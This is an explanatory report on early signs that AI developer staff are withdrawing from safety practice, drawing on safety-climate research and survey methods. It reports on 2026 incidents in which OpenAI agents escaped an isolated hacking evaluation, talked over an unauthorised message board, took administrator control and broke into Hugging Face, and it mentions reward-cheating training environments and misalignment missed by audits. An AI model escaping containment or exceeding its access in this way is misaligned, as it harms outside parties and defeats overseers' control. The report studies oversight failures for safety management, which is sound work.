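# Early signs that AI developer staff are withdrawing from safety practice

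## What safety practice is at an AI developer, and what counts as withdrawing from it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. The abilities that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and a model that works alone for hours may do things its developers never intended. The companies therefore expect their engineers and researchers to test models before release, check what goes into training, respond to alarms and speak up when something looks wrong. "Safety practice" means these steps and anything else a company expects its staff to do to limit harm from a model.

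Safety rules depend on the effort people put into following them. Workers in hospitals, factories and aircraft sometimes skip safety steps, or do them without paying attention, long before anyone gets hurt, and researchers in those fields have spent decades looking for early signs of this. AI developers have much less evidence to draw on. It is hard even to distinguish someone who has stopped bothering with a check from someone who never had time for it, because the check is missing from the records either way.

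### What the companies expect of staff

Companies describe many of the steps in documents they publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies, which typically include testing during training, before deployment and after it.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests that the company runs before deployment, with scores set in advance that indicate the model may have reached a new tier of risk. A low score can help rule out the danger, but people have to investigate further after a high score because it does not establish that the danger is real. Specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model by hand (red-teaming), outside evaluators may run more resource-intensive tests, and staff then judge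 all the evidence together.

Alignment evaluations test what a model is inclined to do, for instance whether it will deceive its users or overstep the limits of a task. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans for systematic assessments of this sort, including attempts to fool the company's own auditing methods. These evaluations can miss problems even when staff do them carefully. Anthropic has since reported that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in this year's security incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed.

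Staff also review code and training environments. A training environment is a task that rewards a model for success, and a badly built one can teach the model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors screen the environments and a human judges the ones they flag. Since a rebuild in spring 2026, each repaired environment has also needed a new certification before it can enter another training run. Anthropic recommends code review to the whole industry as one guard against sabotage by AI models.

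Supervising AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, has only recently become a large part of the job. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using coding agents daily, and this use cost more than $600 a day at list prices. OpenAI estimated that agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher can hardly read everything the agents do and has to choose what to check.

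Some safety work has a time limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Release sign-off is slower and involves more writing. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. When something may have gone wrong, staff follow an incident response plan. They decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity, notify the right teams and look for the root cause. OpenAI learns of such events from employees, as well as from automated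 monitoring, user complaints and calls from regulators or the press. Staff are even more important for raising concerns about problems that have not yet led to an incident, such as a weak test or a hurried schedule, because automated monitoring is unlikely to detect them.

Some of these expectations are more binding than others. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the industry, and it describes the aims in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. OpenAI is still working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and relies on monitoring after release, so an outsider who finds no pre-release test for manipulation can't conclude from this that staff neglected one.

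### One empty field, five explanations

Disengagement is a decline in the effort or attention that a person or team gives to safety practice while remaining in the job. An engineer who has always done the bare minimum has not disengaged, because her effort has not declined. Resignation falls outside the definition and raises separate questions. The definition covers only safety effort, so a person who works sixty hours a week on a product launch can still be disengaged.

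Ruth is a hypothetical evaluation engineer. Before each new version of a model goes to internal users, her company wants someone to read fifty transcripts from a sabotage test and file a short note on them. The test gives the model a chance to spoil a piece of code unnoticed. On Friday a new version goes out with its automatic scores on file but no note.

Perhaps Ruth knows the rule, thinks it sensible and had the afternoon free, but has become disengaged. For a year she read every transcript. Lately she has been reading only a handful, and this week she opened two and then turned to something else.

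But Ruth may have lacked time or tools. Perhaps three versions arrived in the same week, or the transcript viewer was broken, and she worked until ten at night on what she could reach. Or she may have moved from another team in May and believe that the rule covers only public releases, because nobody told her otherwise. She may also disagree openly with the rule. In that case, she wrote to the head of evaluations that random transcripts catch nothing the automatic grader misses, proposed reading the twenty most suspicious ones instead, and said she would file no more notes until someone decided. Or the company may never have given the task to anyone. The form may have a field for the note because somebody copied it from the public-release checklist, in which case filling it in is no more Ruth's duty than anyone else's.

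A manager who counts empty fields cannot tell these cases apart, though each needs a different response. Depending on the case, Ruth may need another reviewer or a working viewer, a briefing, an answer to her proposal, or a clear statement of who is assigned the task. Urging her to take safety more seriously would not help in any of them. If she had objected openly, it could do harm, because an engineer who is lectured on diligence after raising a problem has less reason to raise the next one. A completed field can also mislead, since if Ruth had pasted in last month's note, the file would look complete even though she had stopped reading.

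AI companies' accounts of what went wrong this year mostly describe problems that look like withdrawal from safety practice but have other causes. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and staff could not filter or fix the flawed ones quickly enough. This was a lack of capacity, and the company treated it as one by freezing changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilding the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems.

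A safety control that nobody is responsible for is harder to spot from inside the company. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them, from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk, so it seems unlikely that anyone had the job of checking the filters there. It is unknown how much thought anyone gave to the setting. Similarly, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

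One detail from Anthropic is more ambiguous. In some cases human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Tired or indifferent reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would conscientious reviewers who had a monitor that often raised false alarms, or who had too many flags to check in too little time. Anthropic doesn't give a cause. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the flags more precise, which would address more than one of these possible causes.

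Open disagreement differs from withdrawal because it takes effort. According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against raising the company's published estimate of risk from misaligned models. That dispute was about a risk rating, not a safety rule, but people who have withdrawn from safety practice seldom spend time on such arguments. Overload can also turn into withdrawal. After six months of it, an engineer may no longer try even in a quiet week, and her manager will then need to do more than add a reviewer.

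### Required effort and voluntary effort

Research on workplace safety divides employees' safety behaviour into compliance and participation, a distinction associated with the organisational psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin. Compliance means taking the safety steps the job requires. Participation is voluntary, such as raising a concern that nobody asked for or improving a procedure. Compliance has had somewhat more attention. *Systematic Literature Review on Indicators Use in Safety Management Practices* (Ali, Arifin and colleagues, 2022) covers 25 studies of electricity, gas and related industries, of which 11 dealt with compliance and 8 with participation.

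Ruth complies when she reads the fifty transcripts and files the note. She participates when she notices that the grader misclassifies one kind of sabotage and spends a morning fixing it, or when she tells a colleague on another team that their test has the same fault. Some acts, such as escalating an incident, are harder to classify. Escalation is compliance where the company requires it, but no rule can fully specify the attention Ruth needs to recognise an odd result as a possible incident.

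It is plausible that participation falls first. Nobody expected Ruth to fix the grader, so nobody checks whether she did, and she faces no consequences for leaving it alone. If she skips the note, though, there is an empty field near her name. An employee who is quietly cutting back would start with the effort that no one will miss, so a company that tracks only required steps would see the change late.

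This is a hypothesis, and the order could be reversed. An engineer who cares deeply about dangerous models may find the transcript notes pointless and neglect them while still raising concerns in every meeting. Automation could also turn the required steps into a formality first, if staff come to approve whatever the tool has passed. Deciding between these accounts would require tracking both kinds of effort in the same people over time, which nobody appears to have done at an AI developer.

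### Safety climate, and the trouble with counting incidents

How much effort people give depends partly on what they think the organisation wants. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, defining it as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments" (quoted in Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues, 2020, *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*). "Molar" means concerned with the overall picture rather than the details. For AI developers, the relevant sense is narrower: staff's shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with other goals. An example is what a team expects to happen if an evaluation needs four more days and the launch is in two.

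Climate describes a group, whereas disengagement can be limited to one person. Climate is also distinct from what management announces. Lestari and colleagues surveyed 311 people on three Indonesian construction sites. Respondents rated management commitment highest of six aspects of climate and said their managers put safety first, but they also reported that managers did not express concern when workers ignored the procedures. Teams within one company may have different perceptions, and staff may agree closely or hardly at all, which is one reason to interpret climate survey scales carefully.

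Climate researchers often present their surveys as a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the failure it is meant to warn of. A lagging indicator counts failures after they have happened. Naji, Isha and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Safety Culture on Safety Performance; Mediating Role of Psychosocial Hazard*, give the standard lagging measure in oil and gas, the total recordable incident rate:

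rate = recorded injuries in the year × 200,000 ÷ hours worked in the year

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. At an AI developer, the number of times a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system would be a lagging indicator. The share of flagged environments that reviewers examine before training resumes might be a leading indicator, but only if it changes before failures occur, and few researchers test measures for this. In the review by Ali and colleagues, 7 of the 25 studies checked leading measures against lagging ones, and the other 18 were still defining or developing leading measures.

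Ali and colleagues point out that accidents are so rare that their frequency is statistically unreliable, which makes counting failures a poor measure for a company with few serious incidents. If incidents occur independently at an average of one a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If staff withdraw from their checks and the true rate doubles to two a year, the chance is still e⁻², or about 14%. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Even three such years in a row would occur about 5% of the time at a true rate of one a year, and three years is a very long time in AI development.

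That calculation assumes that the company notices every incident. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its 2026 incidents happened in April, and that nobody there noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a comparable failure. Until then, a count of known incidents would have left out the April one. The count also depends on honest reporting. Lestari and colleagues note that organisations that report diligently look worse than careless ones, so a fall in reported incidents can mean that staff have stopped reporting.

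A record without accidents does not show that the underlying danger is small. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen erosion in the rocket seals on earlier flights, and Feynman pointed out that the lack of a catastrophe on those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. The paper proposes that AI developers should have to present positive evidence of safety, which could include evidence about their safety culture.

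No published study appears to have measured disengagement among an AI developer's staff and linked it to later safety failures. AI companies have described their procedures and some of the places where these broke down, but their accounts include no measure of how staff effort changed beforehand. The studies that do measure disengagement and later failures come mostly from hospitals, construction, energy and aviation, where injuries are easier to count and the required steps change less often than at an AI developer.

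## How withdrawal from safety procedures begins

Safety effort usually declines gradually. Researchers have identified several ways this happens by studying the space programme, corporate computer security, industry and hospitals, and through studies in psychology laboratories and flight simulators. The evidence from AI developers is little more than a small set of interviews and OpenAI's account of what its staff did before its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In the older studies, researchers wanted to explain why people cut back, and seldom examined what an observer would notice first. Early signs therefore have to be inferred from how each kind of decline happens.

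### Exceptions that become normal

Normalisation of deviance happens when people repeatedly depart from a rule, see no harm, and come to treat the departure as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They looked for the cause, tested how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and concluded that the next flight could go ahead.

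Vaughan found a recurring sequence in which a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe landing then became part of the evidence at the next review. By 1985 NASA was accepting damage that would have alarmed the same engineers four years earlier.

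Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed safety rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. In July 1985, for example, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, and then waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's.

An observer may find all the paperwork in place, so they need to read what it says. Suppose the automatic grader in Ruth's sabotage test keeps missing one type of sabotage. The first time, she writes two pages on why the model can still go to internal users. Four versions later, her entry reads "known issue, see March". Someone who reads these waivers in order will see the reasoning get shorter while the problem stays just as large. Citing an old analysis is fine if it still holds, so it also helps to check whether anyone has repeated it on the newer model.

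The engineers Vaughan studied worked hard throughout. Normalisation can therefore begin without disengagement, but it can lead to disengagement once people no longer see a departure from procedure as a departure and so stop examining it.

### Rules that use up people's patience

Some staff stop following a rule even though they still believe it is sensible. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham offered an explanation in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow computer security rules. Employees weighed the lost time and hassle a rule caused them against the benefit they thought it brought to themselves and the company.

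On this account, each person will put up with only a limited amount of such inconvenience. Every rule that slows the main job draws on the same budget, and someone who has used it up starts looking for ways around the next demand, even a small and important one. A good rule can therefore fail because of unrelated rules. The budget is a metaphor based on a few interviews, though, and nobody appears to have measured one at an AI developer.

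The closest evidence from AI comes from *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with eight people whose work touches on the harms of AI systems, including the safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company and an engineering manager at a software company. Teams often skipped hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could fail and whom it could hurt, because they thought it took a lot of time and were unsure how to do it well. One interviewee had tried out their own method at a company, which liked the idea but found the method too complicated for the team's timeline. Another complained that as soon as you finish reviewing the existing work, you have to start again.

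These interviews show that cost matters to people who build AI systems, but many of the teams had perhaps never done the analysis regularly and so had nothing to withdraw from. The sample is also small and drawn from personal contacts. Only 8 of the 37 people in the pool took part, which Martelaro and colleagues attribute partly to the sensitivity of the subject.

If the cause is a limited budget of effort for procedures, the steps that take the most effort should slip first. Ruth's automatic scores, which take her no effort, would still arrive on time, while the transcript notes, which take an afternoon, would come late and get shorter. Timing may also help identify the cause. If her company introduces an unrelated certification form in June and her notes shrink in July, the new form is a likely cause. A shortage of time produces the same pattern, so her manager could give her a free afternoon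 and see whether the notes recover. If they do, she was probably short of time.

### Exhaustion

Exhaustion affects all of a person's work, including the parts she likes. In *Safety at Work* (2011), a meta-analysis of 203 independent samples totaling 186,440 people, Jennifer Nahrgang, Frederick Morgeson and David Hofmann examined how exhaustion relates to safety. The model they used divides working conditions into demands, such as hazards and complexity, and resources, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment.

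In the model, demands wear people down, which makes them work less safely, while resources make them more engaged in their work, which makes them work more safely. The pooled correlations supported both paths. People with more resources also reported less burnout, and people with heavier demands were less engaged. The demand that mattered most varied by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry.

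Of the demands in the meta-analysis, complexity probably applies to AI development more than physical hazards do. Correlations do not show that exhaustion came before accidents, because dealing with an accident can also exhaust people.

To judge whether exhaustion explains a decline in someone's safety work, an observer should look at their other work too. An exhausted engineer answers colleagues more slowly, lets ordinary code reviews wait and stops volunteering for things, usually after a long period of heavy work. Exhaustion is a poor explanation if Ruth's transcript notes have deteriorated but her product work is as good as ever. If both have deteriorated, her manager should look first at her workload and how much support she gets.

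### Leaving it to someone else

People can also keep their standards but decide that the standards do not apply to them in this case. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. In his account, people normally avoid acting badly because they would reproach themselves for it, but they can switch off this self-reproach in eight ways. Two of these are displacing responsibility onto an authority that told them to go ahead and diffusing it across a group in which nobody feels personally accountable.

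Bandura tested diffusion of responsibility in 1975 with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson. Participants set the strength of electric shocks they believed would punish other people for poor decisions. Some thought they alone determined the shock, while others thought the victim would receive the average of three people's settings. Those who thought they shared responsibility chose stronger shocks.

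The structure of safety review at an AI developer encourages the same reasoning, though skipping a transcript is very different from deliberately hurting a stranger. Ruth reads less carefully because a safety board will also look at the release, and the board asks fewer questions because it assumes she would have objected to any problems. Each has some reason to rely on the other, but the release gets less scrutiny than either thinks. Some of the people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed worked where safety analysis was everyone's job. One of them said that a designer on the team was usually left out of discussions because his job title did not contain "AI". Interviewees also described organisations that were discouraged from looking for hazards because knowing about them could make the organisation culpable.

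Staff may voice this reasoning before anyone misses a safety step. They begin to say in meetings, or write in tickets, that security owns the problem, that the board has signed off, or that the model is only for internal use. Such statements are often true. A manager can check by asking the supposed owner, but may find that the company never assigned the task to anyone.

### Trusting a tool that is usually right

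In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people use automated aids. They use "complacency" to mean checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. They distinguish it from automation bias, in which people let the system's advice replace their own judgement, so they miss problems the system does not flag and follow its advice when it is wrong.

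In a typical experiment, volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engines. Occasionally the system fails to report a fault. Volunteers whose system has been consistently reliable notice far fewer of these faults than those whose system has alternated between good and bad spells. The effect depends on having other work to do. People who only watch the engines do much better, which suggests that busy people move their attention to wherever it seems more useful. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it.

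Rarely checking a good tool is a mistake only if a sensible person would check it more often. Critics of the research have argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often a sensible person would check. If a grader errs once in a thousand transcripts and the errors are minor, Ruth is right to spend her time elsewhere. But she learned how reliable the grader was on earlier models, and a new model may deceive it in ways the earlier ones could not.

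Checking less does no visible harm as long as the tool is right. But an observer can see when a reviewer nearly always agrees with the tool, even on borderline cases, and spends less and less time on the raw material. The same issue arises when people who supervise AI agents approve their actions. To find out whether the agreement is justified, a company can plant a few cases that it knows the tool gets wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

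### What OpenAI's staff did between May and July 2026

OpenAI's account of its most serious incident of 2026 offers a rare chance to apply these explanations to real decisions. In July, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws, AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, but only a few paragraphs cover the human decisions.

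In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it did with the observation.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and the activity continued for another week, until it knocked out an internal service late on 4 July.

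Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. They took it offline, revoked credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

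OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published on the same day as the technical report. The post lists weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warning signs among the causes. It also states that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, where the technical report uses "could". Only "should" implies that people fell short of a standard, and neither document specifies what that standard was.

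### How well the explanations fit

Three times in about six weeks, OpenAI staff came across agents that had crossed a boundary. OpenAI mentions no halt after the May sighting, and staff let the work continue in June and restarted it in July. This looks like normalisation of deviance, which could explain the June decision if the on-call staff had heard about the May sighting and were reassured by the lack of harm since. OpenAI does not report whether they had. The explanation does not fit the leaders who handled the July outage, because they did not know that the message board existed and so can't have grown used to it, whereas the NASA officials who accepted new damage to the seals knew about the old damage and reasoned from it.

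Poor information flow fits the record better than disengagement does. By 5 July two sets of employees had seen the agents communicating, one of them only eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of the response had not learned of it. Vaughan described a similar problem at NASA, called structural secrecy, in which the division of work and the reporting lines keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody hides anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, but more exactly, one team knew. Disengagement could still have contributed, because leaders may not find out about a problem if the person who notices it doesn't bother to report it, or reports it to someone with no duty to pass it on.

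It also seems to have been unclear who could decide what. The changes OpenAI announced include severity-based triggers for escalation, a more specific list of the teams that must take part in a response, and clearer rights to pause an activity or approve its restart, so it probably lacked clear versions of these in June. OpenAI also writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which leaves unclear whom they advised and whether they could have stopped the run themselves. Staff in that position might do little because they do not know that the decision is theirs.

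Or they may simply have misjudged the situation, for understandable reasons. The evaluation was designed to make models attack software, so staff could have taken an alert about suspicious network activity as a sign that the test was working. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them, which are different failures. In June, the staff noticed the alert and investigated it, but reached a conclusion that turned out badly.

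The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse in this way, because responders had by then found an administrator-level compromise. Jake Williams, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), considers OpenAI negligent for not adding monitoring to catch further attempts when it knew its agents were exploiting the service. He may be right, but negligence means falling below a standard of care, which people can do even when they are trying hard.

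The responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on Sunday, 5 July, and had a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours later. That speed suggests they still cared about the incident, although it could equally reflect pressure to get the evaluations running again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told two employees who had raised security concerns that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. Such pressure would make stopping a run more burdensome, a condition on which the compliance budget explanation depends, but no published evidence connects it to the on-call decision.

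Any claim that exhaustion contributed is guesswork. Staffing may have been thin, because 27 June was a Saturday and the July outage fell on the Independence Day weekend, but OpenAI has published nothing about the responders' workload. Excessive trust in automation doesn't explain the June decision well, since the automated tool raised the alarm and people decided that it did not warrant a stop. They would have had some reason to discount the tool if it had often raised false alarms, but OpenAI gives no figures on that either. Staff may have trusted the isolated environment too much, as OpenAI had tested it beforehand and believed that it would hold.

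Moral disengagement would show mainly in what people said to each other at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. Without that reasoning, an outsider cannot tell whether the May team assumed that somebody else would deal with the problem.

An outsider also cannot tell whether anyone's effort had fallen, which the definition of disengagement requires. That would take a comparison of how the same on-call staff responded to similar alerts over time. If they had stopped runs in January but no longer did so in June, that decline would need explaining. OpenAI could make this comparison from its own alert history, and could also ask the May team whom it told.

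In August OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. It does not appear to have published the results. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose model misalignment, and comes with six case reports.

The new arrangements have since been tested in one real incident. According to OpenAI's account in the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, a model again reached the live internet in September from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a human responder began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The improvement came within about two months, after the company had extended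 its monitoring and told responders when to pause, which is some evidence that unclear procedures were the earlier problem. But every responder at OpenAI knew by September what had happened in July, so even people who had been neglecting alerts before would probably have answered this one quickly.

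## Asking staff: what surveys measure and how to read them

A company can ask its staff why they let a run continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Psychologists have been writing questionnaires on safety since Zohar's first one in 1980, mostly for factories and hospitals. These record what people perceive and are willing to say, not how carefully they read a transcript. A survey can therefore detect conditions in which people tend to cut back on safety work, or a shift in what a team considers normal, but it cannot measure disengagement directly.

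### Four questionnaires

*A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar, 2000) introduced a scale for single work groups and tested it on 53 groups in one manufacturing company. Workers rate ten items, all about their supervisor. Some cover what supervisors do, such as praising people who follow the rules. Others cover what supervisors seem to expect, such as whether they want people to work faster, rather than by the rules, whenever pressure builds up. Zohar reasoned that workers learn how much safety counts by watching what happens when it gets in the way of output, and that their own supervisor is the person they can watch.

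The seven items in Amy Edmondson's scale, from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), all measure whether people on a team think they can take a personal risk, such as admitting an error. In one item, respondents rate how accurate it is to say that the team often holds a mistake against the person who made it. None of the items mentions safety rules, so a team could get an excellent score and still openly agree to skip its checks.

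The *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire*, or NOSACQ-50, by Pete Kines, Jorma Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), is much longer, with 50 items in seven dimensions. Three cover how much priority management gives to safety, whether it involves workers in decisions, and whether it treats people fairly after an accident. The other four cover the workers themselves, including their commitment to safety, how readily they accept risks, how they talk about and learn from problems, and whether they believe the safety system works. In one item, respondents rate whether they agree that people at their workplace accept dangerous behaviour as long as there are no accidents, which is close to a definition of normalisation of deviance. Each item has four answer options, none of them neutral.

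The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes the *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*. Its 2019 version groups 32 items into ten measures, including teamwork, handoffs, response to error, support from management, and staffing and work pace. One item asks staff to estimate how often people report near misses, which are mistakes caught and corrected before they reach the patient. The staffing and work pace measure is especially useful here because it can help a manager distinguish a team that has lost interest in its checks from one that has no time for them.

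### Rewording the items for an AI evaluation team

None of these questionnaires would work unchanged at an AI developer. The rewordings below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

| Questionnaire | What the original item covers | Illustrative wording for an AI evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Zohar's group scale | Whether the supervisor wants faster work, rather than work by the rules, under pressure | "When a release date is close, my lead wants us to shorten evaluations rather than finish them as planned." |
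| Edmondson's scale | Whether the team holds mistakes against people | "If you find an error in an evaluation you have already signed off, this team will hold it against you." |
| AHRQ hospital survey | How often staff report mistakes caught before they reach the patient | "When we catch a fault in an evaluation before anyone relies on the result, how often do we report it?" |

The illustrative items avoid the word "safety" because at an AI company it could mean many things, from refusing harmful requests to securing the server room. They also name a situation the team meets often. Everyone on an evaluation team has worked towards a release date, but few have seen a serious incident.

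A company that rewords the items can no longer compare its scores with those of organisations that used the original, and it has to check again that the items belong together. Rewording also cannot change the fact that a factory worker who ignores a safety rule may lose a finger, while a poor evaluation mostly endangers people outside the company. Because factory workers have more to lose, their answers may be more closely tied to what they do.

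### When a team has a score

Safety climate belongs to a group, but individuals fill in the questionnaires. Before averaging their answers into a team score, researchers check that the items are about the team rather than the respondent, and that its members roughly agree. The usual measure of agreement is r_wg, which Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf introduced in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias* (1984). For a single item,

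r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E, with σ²_E = (A² − 1)/12

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, A is the number of answer options, and σ²_E is the variance expected if everyone picked an option at random. With five options, σ²_E is (25 − 1)/12 = 2. r_wg is 1 when all members give the same answer and 0 when their answers vary as much as random picks would. By a common rule of thumb, researchers average a team's answers when r_wg is at least 0.70.

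Suppose Ruth's team and her company's cyber team, with five people each, rate the statement "My lead wants us to finish evaluations as planned, even when a release date is close", where 5 means strong agreement. The cyber team answers 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, and Ruth's team answers 5, 5, 5, 1 and 4. Both teams average 4. AHRQ reports the percentage of favourable answers instead of an average, but that is also the same for both teams, since four out of five people in each chose a 4 or a 5.

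The squared distances from the mean add up to 2 in the cyber team. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of people) gives a variance of 0.5, so r_wg = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and the team passes. In Ruth's team the squared distances add up to 12, so the variance is 3 and r_wg = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. A negative value means the answers are more scattered than random picks would be, which can happen when people see the same team very differently. Researchers often record negative values as zero, which removes the split from the results.

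The company should not give Ruth's team a score under the rule of thumb, but the lone 1 may be the most useful answer in the survey. Perhaps Ruth gave it. If her four colleagues build the tests and only she reads transcripts in the last days before a release, nobody else would have heard the lead tell her to stop after ten. The 1 could also have come from someone who misread the scale or is angry with the lead about something unrelated. The company cannot tell from the number alone, and it shouldn't try to work out who answered 1 in a survey it has called anonymous. It could have someone from outside the team ask all five members how the last release went.

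High agreement can mislead too. If five people each picked one of five options at random, their r_wg would reach 0.75 about 6% of the time, so a company with fifty such teams could expect about three to pass by chance. Politeness is a bigger problem. If half of a large group answers 4 and the other half 5 because those seem the polite answers, r_wg comes to about 0.88, even though the members may share no view of their team. One remedy is to compare the team's answers with random answers that lean towards the favourable end. *Answers to 20 Questions About Interrater Reliability and Interrater Agreement* (James LeBreton and Jenell Senter, 2008) lists a variance of 1.34 for a slight lean on a five-point scale. Using 1.34 instead of 2 lowers the cyber team's r_wg from 0.75 to 0.63, so it no longer passes.

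Researchers use two intraclass correlations to check whether teams differ, since agreement within teams doesn't establish this. ICC(1) is the share of the total variation in individual answers that is associated with team membership. If everyone in the company gives much the same answer, r_wg will be high in every team but ICC(1) will be close to zero, because the company has one climate rather than a separate one for each team. ICC(2) measures how reliably team averages distinguish one team from another. It rises with team size because individual differences average out in larger groups. If ICC(1) is 0.1, ICC(2) is about 0.36 for teams of five and about 0.69 for teams of twenty. Evaluation teams are often small, so ranking them by average score may produce mostly noise.

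An average also means little without its scale. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 people at a global consulting firm and found that those who reported more psychological safety were more likely to use AI tools at work. The average psychological safety score was 3.91, but the paper gives a seven-point scale in its description of the method and a five-point scale in a note to the results. A score of 3.91 is clearly favourable on a five-point scale but slightly below neutral on a seven-point one.

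### A survey followed by interviews

In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with interviews at their own employer, DNV, a Norwegian company that provides assurance and risk management to industries such as shipping and energy. They studied cybersecurity culture, not AI safety, but the behaviour they examined is similar: following tedious rules, noticing when something looks odd, and telling somebody.

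In January and February 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 371 people in two countries and then interviewed 30. They chose the countries based on results from DNV's phishing simulations, in which the company sends its staff imitations of emails that criminals use to steal passwords. Country 1 had generally done better than other countries and Country 2 worse, though the paper later describes Country 1 as doing worse.

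The questionnaire did little to explain the gap. Average scores ran from 3.86 to 4.68 out of 5, and the countries differed significantly on one of nine dimensions. A manager who saw only the scores would have concluded that both countries were in good shape.

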